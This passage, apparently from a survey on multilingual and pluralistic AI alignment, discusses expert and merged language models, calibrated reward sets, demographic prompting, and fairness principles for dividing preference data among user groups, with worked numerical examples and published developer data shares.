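In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) separated the languages further. They trained several copies of a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, called experts, each on a different part of the corpus. If the language of a text is known, the developer uses the expert trained on that language. Otherwise, all the experts can predict the next token, and the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts whose training text resembles the input.

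Eight experts, each trained on two similar languages, had an average perplexity of 11.77 across 16 languages, compared with 12.68 for a single model trained on all of them. Both setups used 21 billion training tokens in total. Perplexity fell in every language, from 13.68 to 10.52 in Hindi but only from 12.69 to 12.55 in English. Some of the gain may come from how the tokens were allocated, because each pair of languages got an eighth of them regardless of how much text it had. The improvement on tasks was smaller. Without examples in the prompt, the experts scored 1.7 points higher than the single model on choosing the right ending for a story and 0.1 points lower on XNLI.

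In runs with half as many tokens, Blevins and colleagues also trained 16 experts on one language each. These did worse than the two-language experts for 15 of the 16 languages, and some did worse than the single shared model. The exception was Swahili, which had been paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Training on one language avoids interference but also loses positive transfer, and with a well-chosen partner the benefit of transfer was greater than the harm from interference.

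Mixture-of-experts models, like those of Dag and colleagues, fall between sharing all parameters and giving each group its own. A router trained with the rest of the network picks an expert for each token, so nobody has to label the language. But the router doesn't reserve any expert for a small language.

### Merging models after training

A developer can merge the separate models into one by combining their parameters. Simple merging averages them. TIES, a more selective method, discards small changes from fine-tuning, and where the remaining changes to a parameter differ in direction, it keeps only those in the majority direction. Suppose fine-tuning on three languages changed a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The plain average is +0.1. TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two, giving +0.3, so the merged parameter doesn't include the change the third language needed.

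In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Aya 23 separately on English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, using both general and safety examples. They merged the six models with TIES and compared the result with one model trained on all the data mixed, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Merging reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6% more than mixing did, and raised the win rate on general requests by up to 3.8 points. However, they searched for good merging settings but used a single mixture of languages for the baseline. Tuning the mixture might have closed some of the gap.

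More recent evidence favours mixing. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters to write out its reasoning in the language of the prompt, so that users can follow it. They trained ten specialists on English and one other language, five regional models on English and two others, and one joint model on English and all ten. All three kinds of model were about equally accurate in English and the other languages they had trained on, so there was no sign of negative interference.

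The joint model did much better in languages where it had no reasoning examples. On school mathematics, the specialists reasoned in the prompt's language 14% of the time, the regional models 35% and the joint model 60%. Each language supplied at most 5,000 examples, so the joint model probably had more non-English reasoning data in total, which could explain part of the rise.

Mofakhami and colleagues then merged the separately trained models. The merged model had the best accuracy but reasoned entirely in English. They attribute this to averaging, which cancelled out what each model had learned about when to use its own language. An English reasoning model that was later trained on the other languages used the right language more often, but lost accuracy and sometimes confused languages. Mixing the data from the start gave the best compromise.

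The two studies' results may differ because of what their models had to learn. All six of Aakanksha and colleagues' models learned to avoid harmful answers, so merging could combine similar changes. Mofakhami and colleagues' models all learned to reason in English, but each also learned a different set of other languages. Merging seems to preserve what models have in common better than their differences, which makes it a poor remedy for groups with opposed preferences.

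*Merge and Conquer* (2026) found a similar trade-off when adding language abilities to instruction-tuned models by merging. A model merged for one language usually did better in that language than a model merged for several, but the multilingual merges performed more evenly across languages and still improved on the original in almost every one. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) traces some of the losses in merged translation models to their upper layers, where fine-tuning concentrates what is specific to a language. Restoring a target language's own upper layers improved its translations. Merging also lets groups avoid pooling their data, which matters when privacy rules or licences prevent sharing.

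### Several reward functions

Separate parameters don't resolve a disagreement if the developer can't tell which group a prompt comes from. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid the pooled reward by fitting a set of reward functions, each with a weight, such that

total weight of the functions that prefer A to B = share of people who prefer A to B

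for every pair of answers. They call such a set pairwise calibrated. In the 80:20 example, one function that prefers A, with a weight of 80%, and another that prefers B, with a weight of 20%, would match the split exactly. The developer then tunes a separate language model on each function.

The system can show users answers from all the models, use the model that best fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Both groups can get the answer they want if users choose, but a random pick still usually gives the smaller group an answer it doesn't want.

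The set of reward functions can be small. Suppose a developer could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen people and weight them equally. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of k people must do as well as the average choice. So 25 functions are enough to keep the average squared error to 0.01, an error of about 10 percentage points, for a population of any size.

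This proves that a small set exists but doesn't help to find it, because nobody can observe people's reward functions directly. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even if the developer knows the exact split on every pair. Their practical method builds the set one function at a time:

1. It trains a reward model to predict the share of raters who preferred each answer.
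2. It calculates where the current set is still wrong and trains the next reward model on those errors.
3. It recalculates all the weights and returns to step 2.

The method needs several ratings of each pair, so it can't use datasets that record only the majority's choice. On four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 raters per pair, two to four reward models were usually enough to beat the best possible single function that picks a winner for each pair, and improvement levelled off at about six models. That baseline is easy to beat. If raters prefer A to B by 80:20, a function that always picks A has a squared error of 0.04, while an ordinary reward model that gives A an 80% chance of winning has no error. The set of reward models helps later, during tuning, when a single reward would push the model towards the majority's answer.

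The functions also may not correspond to any real group. Suppose people are split evenly on formality and on length. Half might want formal, long answers and half casual, short ones, or half might want formal, short answers and half casual, long ones. If each pair of answers differs only in formality or only in length, both populations produce the same 50:50 splits, so the data can't distinguish them. A calibrated set could therefore consist of models that nobody wants, even though the proportions are right for every pair.

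Halpern and colleagues also want to keep extreme views out of the set. They measure how often each function disagrees with a random person, and prove that removing functions with very high disagreement does only limited damage to calibration. But a minority can look extreme by this measure. If the two groups in the 80:20 example disagree about every pair, the smaller group's function disagrees with a random person 80% of the time and the larger group's 20%. A developer who removed functions with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the smaller group's views.

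### Personal rewards from shared parts

A developer could also fit a reward function for each person. Few people would provide enough judgements to train one from scratch, but the shared-trait model that Mukherjee and colleagues used for groups works for individuals too. Each person's reward is then the sum of the shared trait scores, each multiplied by that person's weight for the trait.

Suppose answer A scores 2 points higher than B on brevity and 1 point lower on warmth. For someone with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth, the reward gap is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that they choose A. For someone with weights of 0.25 and 1.5, the gap is −1 and the predicted chance is 27%.

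The weak point is the choice of traits. If members of a small religious community care about something that none of the traits measures, no set of weights can represent their preferences. Their distinctive concerns are also the least likely to become a shared trait, because they supply few of the judgements. Halpern and colleagues argue that personalisation can also create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small set of reward functions.

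### Naming the group in the prompt

The simplest option is to add a description of the user to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether this brings a model's ratings closer to those of the group described. They asked 23 open-weight models (11 base and 12 instruction-tuned, with 4 to 70 billion parameters) to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails. The data contained 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known.

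Each model rated every text without a profile, then with profiles such as "woman" or "Black woman". The researchers took the probability the model gave each point on a five-point scale and compared these probabilities with the ratings of people in the named group. Their similarity score depends on how far the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

On a five-point scale, two men rated one comment 2 and two rated it 3, while two women rated it 1, one rated it 3 and one rated it 5. The averages are identical, but turning the men's ratings into the women's takes four steps in total, or one step per rating. The largest possible distance is four steps per rating, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

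Even without a profile, every instruction-tuned model matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated raters better than those with less education. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

Although the average effect on instruction-tuned models was small, some groups gained and others lost. Similarity rose for White raters and men but fell for women, Asian raters and Black raters, with the largest drop for Black raters (0.033). People with at most a high-school education gained and people with graduate degrees lost, so the split wasn't simply between majorities and minorities. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women. No minority profile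 lost similarity on politeness.

To see why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each group's real difference from the overall average with the change its profile caused. The table shows the results for offensiveness in instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average rating | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
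| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models rated them as more offensive when prompted to answer as a woman. For Black raters, the models exaggerated a real difference by about half. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the models gave higher ones when prompted to answer as an Asian person. The researchers conclude that these prompts activate stereotypes about what a group finds offensive or polite.

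The models had probably started out rating the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did, so any further rise made the match worse. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain this loss. If the models had started at the average human rating, 0.052 below Black raters, a rise of 0.080 would have brought them closer, to 0.028 above. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in offensiveness ratings and the change in similarity was −0.93. Whether a profile helped or hurt therefore depended mainly on whether it happened to correct a model's general error.

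Profiles helped base models for every group, which suggests that instruction tuning causes the problem, but the study doesn't show which part of the tuning data is responsible. It also measures ratings, not whether people like the answers they get. Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, but they trained the model on that group's preferences, so it could associate the name with real judgements instead of whatever it had already learned about the group.

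### Which losses each method can prevent

| Method | Limited data | Limited capacity | Conflicting updates | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules and separate experts | No, and small groups may have too little for their own | Yes | Yes, in the separate parts | Only if the group is known |
| Merging separate models | No | No, the merged model is no larger | Partly, since conflicts can return in merging | No |
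| Several reward functions | No | Only if each has its own full model | Only if each has its own full model | Yes, if users can choose |
| Personal rewards from shared parts | Partly, by using other people's judgements | No | No | Yes, for tastes the parts can express |
| Group named in the prompt, no training | No | No | No | Unreliable |

None of these methods creates data for a group that has little, and the methods that separate groups most completely also keep that group from benefiting from other groups' data. For languages, a reasonable compromise is to share most of the model and, where separate parts are needed, to give one to each group of related languages.

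Disagreement is harder to handle because the developer usually has to know or guess who is asking. Suppose a model in the 80:20 example guesses each user's group and is right 80% of the time for both groups. It then satisfies 80% of requests, the same as a model that always gives the larger group's answer. The smaller group's success rate rises from 0% to 80%, but the larger group's falls from 100% to 80%. Tailoring the answers satisfies more people overall only if the guesses are more than 80% accurate.

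Better guesses require more information about users, often about things they would rather keep private, such as religion, health or politics. Someone who obtains these profiles could use them to discriminate against people or manipulate them. Leaving out the group labels doesn't solve this, because a set of personal weights that predicts how someone judges answers about abortion also reveals what they think about it. Letting users pick from a few styles avoids guessing and requires much less information. But many prompts will come from people who haven't picked a style, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences the default answer follows.

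## On what grounds data is divided among groups

Measurements of interference cannot show whose preferences the default answer should follow, or how much of the data each group should supply. Halpern and colleagues point out that using a pooled reward decides these questions even if the developer does not, and hides the rule by which they were decided.

### One budget, six principles

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 preference pairs for a model with three groups of users. Group A has 70% of the users, B has 25% and C has 5%. With unlimited data, 90% of the answers to A and B would be good, but only 80% of those to C, whose requests are harder. A group with 1,000 pairs falls 10 points short of its ceiling, and each doubling of its pairs halves the shortfall. With n thousand pairs, a group therefore gets

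good answers = ceiling − 10/n

The model's input identifies which group is asking, and one group's pairs don't affect the others, so the groups compete only for the budget. The numbers are invented.

| Principle | Pairs for A, B, C | Good answers for A | Good answers for B | Good answers for C | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by number of users | 7,000 / 2,500 / 500 | 88.6% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 86.5% |
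| Equal shares | 3,333 each | 87.0% | 87.0% | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| Greatest total benefit | 5,362 / 3,205 / 1,433 | 88.1% | 86.9% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Priority to the worst-off | 890 / 890 / 8,220 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 75% | 5,007 / 2,993 / 2,000 | 88.0% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

C's share of the budget ranges from 5% to 82%. Excluding priority to the worst-off, the principles differ by only 0.6 points for the average user but by 17 points for C, so the average is of little use for choosing among them.

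Dividing data by number of users gives every user an equal amount. But the number of users partly reflects how well the model already works, since people who get bad answers tend to leave. If C's speakers were 20% of potential users, counting speakers instead of current users would give C 2,000 pairs and 75% good answers.

Equal shares give every group the same amount, so the result depends on how the developer defines the groups and whether the developer divides pairs or money equally. If C's annotators cost three times as much as the other groups' annotators, an equal share of the money buys only 1,111 pairs for C, and C's rate of good answers falls from 77% to 71%.

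The greatest total benefit means the most good answers overall. Here the small group gets almost three times its population share. Rolf and colleagues' formula also gives the small group more than its population share.

Giving priority to the worst-off means moving pairs to C until A and B are no better served than C. Compared with equal shares, C gains 1.8 points while A and B each lose 8.2. Anyone who holds this view must accept that C's small gain matters more than a much larger loss to 95% of the users.

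In the table, the guaranteed minimum raises C to 75% and then allocates the remaining data where it does the most good. The average user gets only 0.05 points less than under the greatest total benefit. But the developer has to justify choosing 75%. Any minimum up to 73% would have no effect, a minimum of 78.8% would give the same allocation as priority to the worst-off, and a higher one would be impossible to meet.

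The sixth principle is to let the people affected decide. Suppose everyone votes for whichever row of the table is best for their own group. With one vote per user, A's majority chooses shares by number of users. With one vote per group, equal shares beat every other row by two votes to one. Someone must therefore decide who gets a vote before the vote can settle anything, and that decision raises the same dispute between counting people and counting groups. (Real voters may of course care about fairness as well as their own answers.)

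People can also misreport what they want. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on parties who report their preferences strategically to influence the final model. In the example, suppose the developer gives priority to the worst-off group, judged by each group's own ratings, and A's members rate their answers 10 points too low. A's pairs rise from 890 to about 4,590, and its true share of good answers rises from 78.8% to 87.8%, while B and C each lose a point.

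### From the average towards the worst-off

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines some of these principles into a single formula. Here, an AI model guesses each person's preferences from a profile. These guesses are cheap but more accurate for some people than for others. The developer can replace a limited number of them with real human labels and must decide whose labels to buy.

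A person's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels. If the AI gives a 70% chance to an answer that the person does choose, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A human label has no error. The method, called welfare-aware preference acquisition, maximises the sum over all people of

w · (U + ε)^ρ / ρ

where w is the person's weight, ε is a small positive constant and ρ is at most 1. (At ρ = 0, a logarithm takes the place of the power.) With ρ = 1, the sum is a weighted average of utilities. As ρ falls, the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone with a low utility.

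The formula can also divide the budget in the three-group case, with U as the share of good answers, ε set to zero and every user given the same weight.

| ρ | Pairs for C | Good answers for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,433 | 73.0% |
| −5 | about 2,080 | 75.2% |
| −50 | about 5,900 | 78.3% |
| Towards minus infinity | 8,220 | 78.8% |

A power of −5 has about the same effect here as a guaranteed minimum of 75%. The groups' utilities are fairly close together, so even an extreme power separates them only moderately.

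The method chooses one label at a time. With M comparisons per person, the value of the next label is approximately

(s / M) · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where s is the expected error of the AI's guess. The developer can't know this error before buying the label, so predictions from three other models stand in for the person's answer. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible result for the estimated utilities.

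### What a plain average can miss

Ding and colleagues use a small example to show that maximising the plain average can fail a group even when the budget could meet every group's needs. Two groups have one person each, with one comparison per person, and the budget covers one human label. Without the label, group 1 has a utility of 0.1 and group 2 has 0.05. The label raises its recipient's utility to 1. Group 1 needs a utility of 1, while group 2 needs only the 0.05 it already has. Maximising the average gives the label to group 2 and leaves group 1 at 0.1, although giving it to group 1 would meet both groups' needs.

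| Who gets the label | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Both needs met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | Yes |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | No |

The average is higher if group 2 gets the label, because group 2 starts lower and has more to gain. Group 1 then stays at 0.1. The proof replaces 0.1 with δ and 0.05 with δ/2, where δ is any number between 0 and 1. Giving the label to group 2 always raises the average by δ/4 more than giving it to group 1, so group 1 can be left with a value as close to 0 as one likes.

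The example is a weaker argument against averages than it first appears. Whichever group gets the label, the other is left with almost no utility. A rule that prioritises the worst-off group also gives the label to group 2, since the lowest utility is then 0.1 instead of 0.05. Only the groups' stated needs, which are very unequal, favour group 1. The proof therefore supports a guaranteed minimum, provided that someone can justify why one group needs perfect labels and the other needs hardly any accuracy.

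Unequal weights can fix the problem. Counting group 1's utility about 6% more than group 2's is enough to reverse the choice. Ding and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist whenever the groups don't overlap and the budget can meet every group's needs. But the weights depend on those needs, so a developer still has to decide what each group is owed.

A further theorem shows that if a single allocation is best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative ρ always leads to that allocation, whatever the weights. A developer therefore can't use the weights to favour a particular group while also giving absolute priority to the worst-off.

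### When the principle changes the data but not the model

Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with synthetic preferences. They picked 10% of the people at random as a priority group and obtained human labels for 20% of all comparisons. The table shows utilities, multiplied by 100, for the people in the African collection.

| Choice of human labels | Average | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
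|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Their method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Their method, double weight for the priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The last setting lowered the average only slightly and helped the priority group a lot. But the worst-served 10% did slightly worse, even though the lower ρ was meant to protect them. With ρ = 1, doubling the priority group's weight gave it more than a third of the labels. Lowering ρ to −5 offset part of the harm to everyone else. Without a priority group, the same change raised the utility of the worst-served 10% by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in the four main collections.

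The weak effect of ρ follows from the formula. The experiments set ε to 0.5, so with ρ = −5, a gain to someone with a utility of 0.77 counts only 1.58 times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.87. Membership in the priority group doubles the weight of a person's gain.

Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the resulting labels. In the two collections where they compared four combinations of weights and ρ, the choice of combination changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. Choosing labels at random instead of by their method had a larger effect, worsening results by at least 0.37 points.

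This may not hold for real groups, because the priority group was a random sample and so had no distinctive preferences for the model to learn. A religious minority, for example, might gain more from extra labels or lose more without them. Utility here measures how accurately the data or the model predicts a person's choices, not whether that person is happy with the answers.

### A limit on each group's loss

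Some guarantees are set relative to a group's own best possible result instead of other groups' results. In the three-group case, the developer could promise each group 95% of its ceiling, which is 85.5% good answers for A and B and 76% for C. This takes 6,944 pairs and leaves 3,056 to allocate freely. The developer could not guarantee 85.5% to every group, because C's ceiling is 80%.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee of this relative kind for their GLHF method. As the data grows, the limit on every group's distortion (its best value from a fixed mixture of answers, relative to the value it gets) approaches

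(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, and it has nothing to do with the β in DPO.

| β | Limit on distortion | Share of its best value that a group is sure to get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because if they always choose the answer they value more, their choices don't show how strong their preferences are. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more in the worst case, when nothing visible about the users indicates their tastes. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

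The proof rests on several assumptions:

- There is one prompt with a fixed list of answers.
- The developer names the groups in advance and can see who belongs to them, both in training and in use.
- Each comparison comes from a different person, drawn at random from the people the model will serve.
- Every answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β for everyone.

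The last assumption is doubtful for real groups, because the choices of hurried raters look like weak preferences.

The guarantee is also much weaker for small groups until there is a lot of data. With a limited number of comparisons, the proof allows some fixed mixture of answers to be more popular with a group than the model's answers. Popularity is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it, so the margin can't be more than 1. The allowed margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group.

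For three groups, four possible answers, 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 0.53 for a group with 70% of the users and 2.29 for a group with 5%. The second figure is larger than the largest possible margin, so it is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3.7 million comparisons on a single prompt. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and the method did well in the coffee test, but a developer couldn't offer this bound to a small community as a guarantee.

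### Levelling down

Some fairness rules measure only the gap between groups. With equal shares in the three-group case, A and B get 87% good answers and C gets 77%. A developer could close this gap by discarding 2,564 pairs each from A and B. All three groups would then get 77%, which makes A and B worse off without helping C.

This is the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit raised against the view that inequality is bad in itself. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods reach equality in practice by making some or all groups worse off. They propose "levelling up" instead, with minimum standards that a system must meet for every group.

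The objection applies to some principles more than others. Under a rule that minimises the gap, throwing the pairs away is better than keeping them. Under priority to the worst-off, the two options rank equally, because C has 77% in both cases. Under Ding and colleagues' formula, throwing the pairs away is worse for any fixed ρ, since a loss to anyone lowers the sum. A developer who wants to help the worst-off without levelling down can therefore use a moderately negative ρ, or break ties in favour of the better-served groups.

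One egalitarian reply comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that equality is one value among several. On his view, 77% for everyone can be better in one respect than 87%, 87% and 77%, and still be worse overall. This makes the egalitarian position consistent, but the developer has a reason to throw the pairs away only if equality outweighs what A and B lose.

A more practical reply is that the groups may compete. If people in A and C use the model to write applications for the same jobs, A's better answers can keep people in C from getting interviews. Making A's answers worse then helps C, so the example is no longer a pure case of levelling down. This reply is weak when the model explains a medicine's side effects, because a good answer for A does not make C worse off.

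One can also defend a gap rule as a way to pressure developers. A company that cannot release a model until the gap is small has a reason to collect more data from C. This works only if more data would help. In the example, C can never get above 80%, so the company could comply with a strict rule only by making the model worse for A and B.

### When nobody has to lose

Most of this dispute is unnecessary if a change helps C and harms nobody. In the three-group case, no such change is possible with a fixed budget, because every pair added for one group must come from another. It is possible with a larger budget. If pairs are first allocated by number of users, adding 1,500 for C would raise its good answers from 60% to 75% without changing the results for A and B.

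In real training, too, a change is sometimes a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps some groups and harms none. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding eleven languages to the English data was a Pareto improvement for the larger model but not for the smaller one. It therefore makes sense to try a larger model, or data that helps several groups, before arguing about which groups should give something up.

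But knowing that a change is a Pareto improvement tells us only that it is better than doing nothing. Giving the 1,500 extra pairs to A would also be a Pareto improvement, since A would gain 0.25 points and B and C would lose nothing. The groups would still have to agree on which improvement to choose. In this example, anyone who wants the highest average would give the pairs to C, which raises the average by 0.75 points, compared with 0.38 for B and 0.18 for A.

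People who think inequality is bad in itself may also object to a Pareto improvement that widens the gap, such as giving all the extra pairs to A. The dispute disappears only when the change also helps the worst-served group at least as much as the others.

### What developers publish

Salaries, licences and the availability of existing datasets can affect how developers divide data among groups as much as any principle does. Some developers publish enough information to compare each group's share of the data with the reasons they give for the division.

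*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., 2026) comes closest to giving languages equal shares. Cohere's 3.35-billion-parameter model covers 70 languages. In the fine-tuning mixture for all regions, English has 13.8% and code 3.5%, while every other language has between 0.9% and 1.9%. Welsh and Bengali have 1.1% each, although Bengali has hundreds of times as many speakers.

Salamanca and colleagues say they aim for balanced performance across languages. They attribute the remaining differences to the available data, since some datasets exist only in English and others cover only some of the languages. They also trained a separate model for South Asia, and the English share of its data mixture rises to 46.2%. The shares of Hindi and code rise by about the same factor, which suggests that the amount of English data stayed the same while the total shrank. A group can thus have a high share just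 because other groups were left out.

Equal shares did not produce equal results. On translation from English, the all-regions model scores 0.58 for Welsh and 0.11 for Wolof, which has 1.0% of the mixture. The score measures overlap with a reference translation, so it is only a rough basis for comparing languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) likewise finds Tiny Aya strongest in the languages with the most resources and weak in those with fewer, compared with other models of up to 9 billion parameters. But that test includes languages such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, which Tiny Aya does not officially support.

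*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model meant to serve European citizens in all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Its post-training data is 60% English, 20% other languages and 20% code, mathematics and science, so the 34 languages other than English average about 0.6% each. The dataset description covers how the developers collected and filtered public sources, but gives no reason for this split. The split looks more like a result of what those sources contained than a decision about how much data each language should get.

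*Apertus*, from Switzerland, gives more weight to a particular community. Its fine-tuning data has 46,170 examples for Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, and 6,179 for Swiss German dialects. The part set aside for African languages has 7,339 examples, though other multilingual parts may add to this. Speaker counts could not justify these numbers. The developers cite Romansh's status as a Swiss national language, the vulnerability of its community and the lack of other resources. This is a seventh kind of reason, a special duty to some of the people a model serves, and it resembles the use of a priority group in Ding and colleagues' formula.

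The Apertus developers also relied on test results and the law. They revised the mixture eight times and checked each version on their benchmarks, an approach similar to seeking the greatest total benefit. They excluded data whose licence didn't clearly permit reuse, and accepted lower scores as a result. In one comparison, this filter reduced the average benchmark score from 0.443 to 0.417.

The developers also wrote a charter of eleven principles for how the model should behave and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% of responses agreed with the principles. Another AI model then used the charter to score answers to controversial prompts. But the respondents judged finished principles, such as preventing harm and communicating respectfully, that few people would disagree with. The survey had no question about how much data each language or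 community should supply, and it covered only Swiss residents, although the model has users in many countries.

Among the large commercial laboratories, Meta published some figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). General English made up 52.7% of the fine-tuning examples and multilingual data 3.0%. In the human preference data, the shares were 82.0% and 5.2%. The tables don't divide the multilingual data by language, so they don't show how many examples were in Thai or Hindi, for instance.

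These published shares are for languages, sources or subjects. None shows the age, religion, politics or income of the people whose judgements shaped the model, and in some cases the developers may not know. For Apertus and EuroLLM-22B, ready-made reward models from the Skywork family scored many of the candidate answers. Apertus's developers report that the one they used was trained on 26 million preference pairs, which people and AI systems had selected together. If anyone recorded how those judgements were divided among groups of people, the record would be in that earlier dataset.

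The developers of many leading models don't publish even the share of training data in each language. *EuroLLM-22B* notes that most leading models are either closed or come with little information about their training data. Outsiders can test how well a model serves Tamil speakers, but they can't tell whether a poor result comes from a small share of the data, a lack of capacity or a decision to put other groups first.
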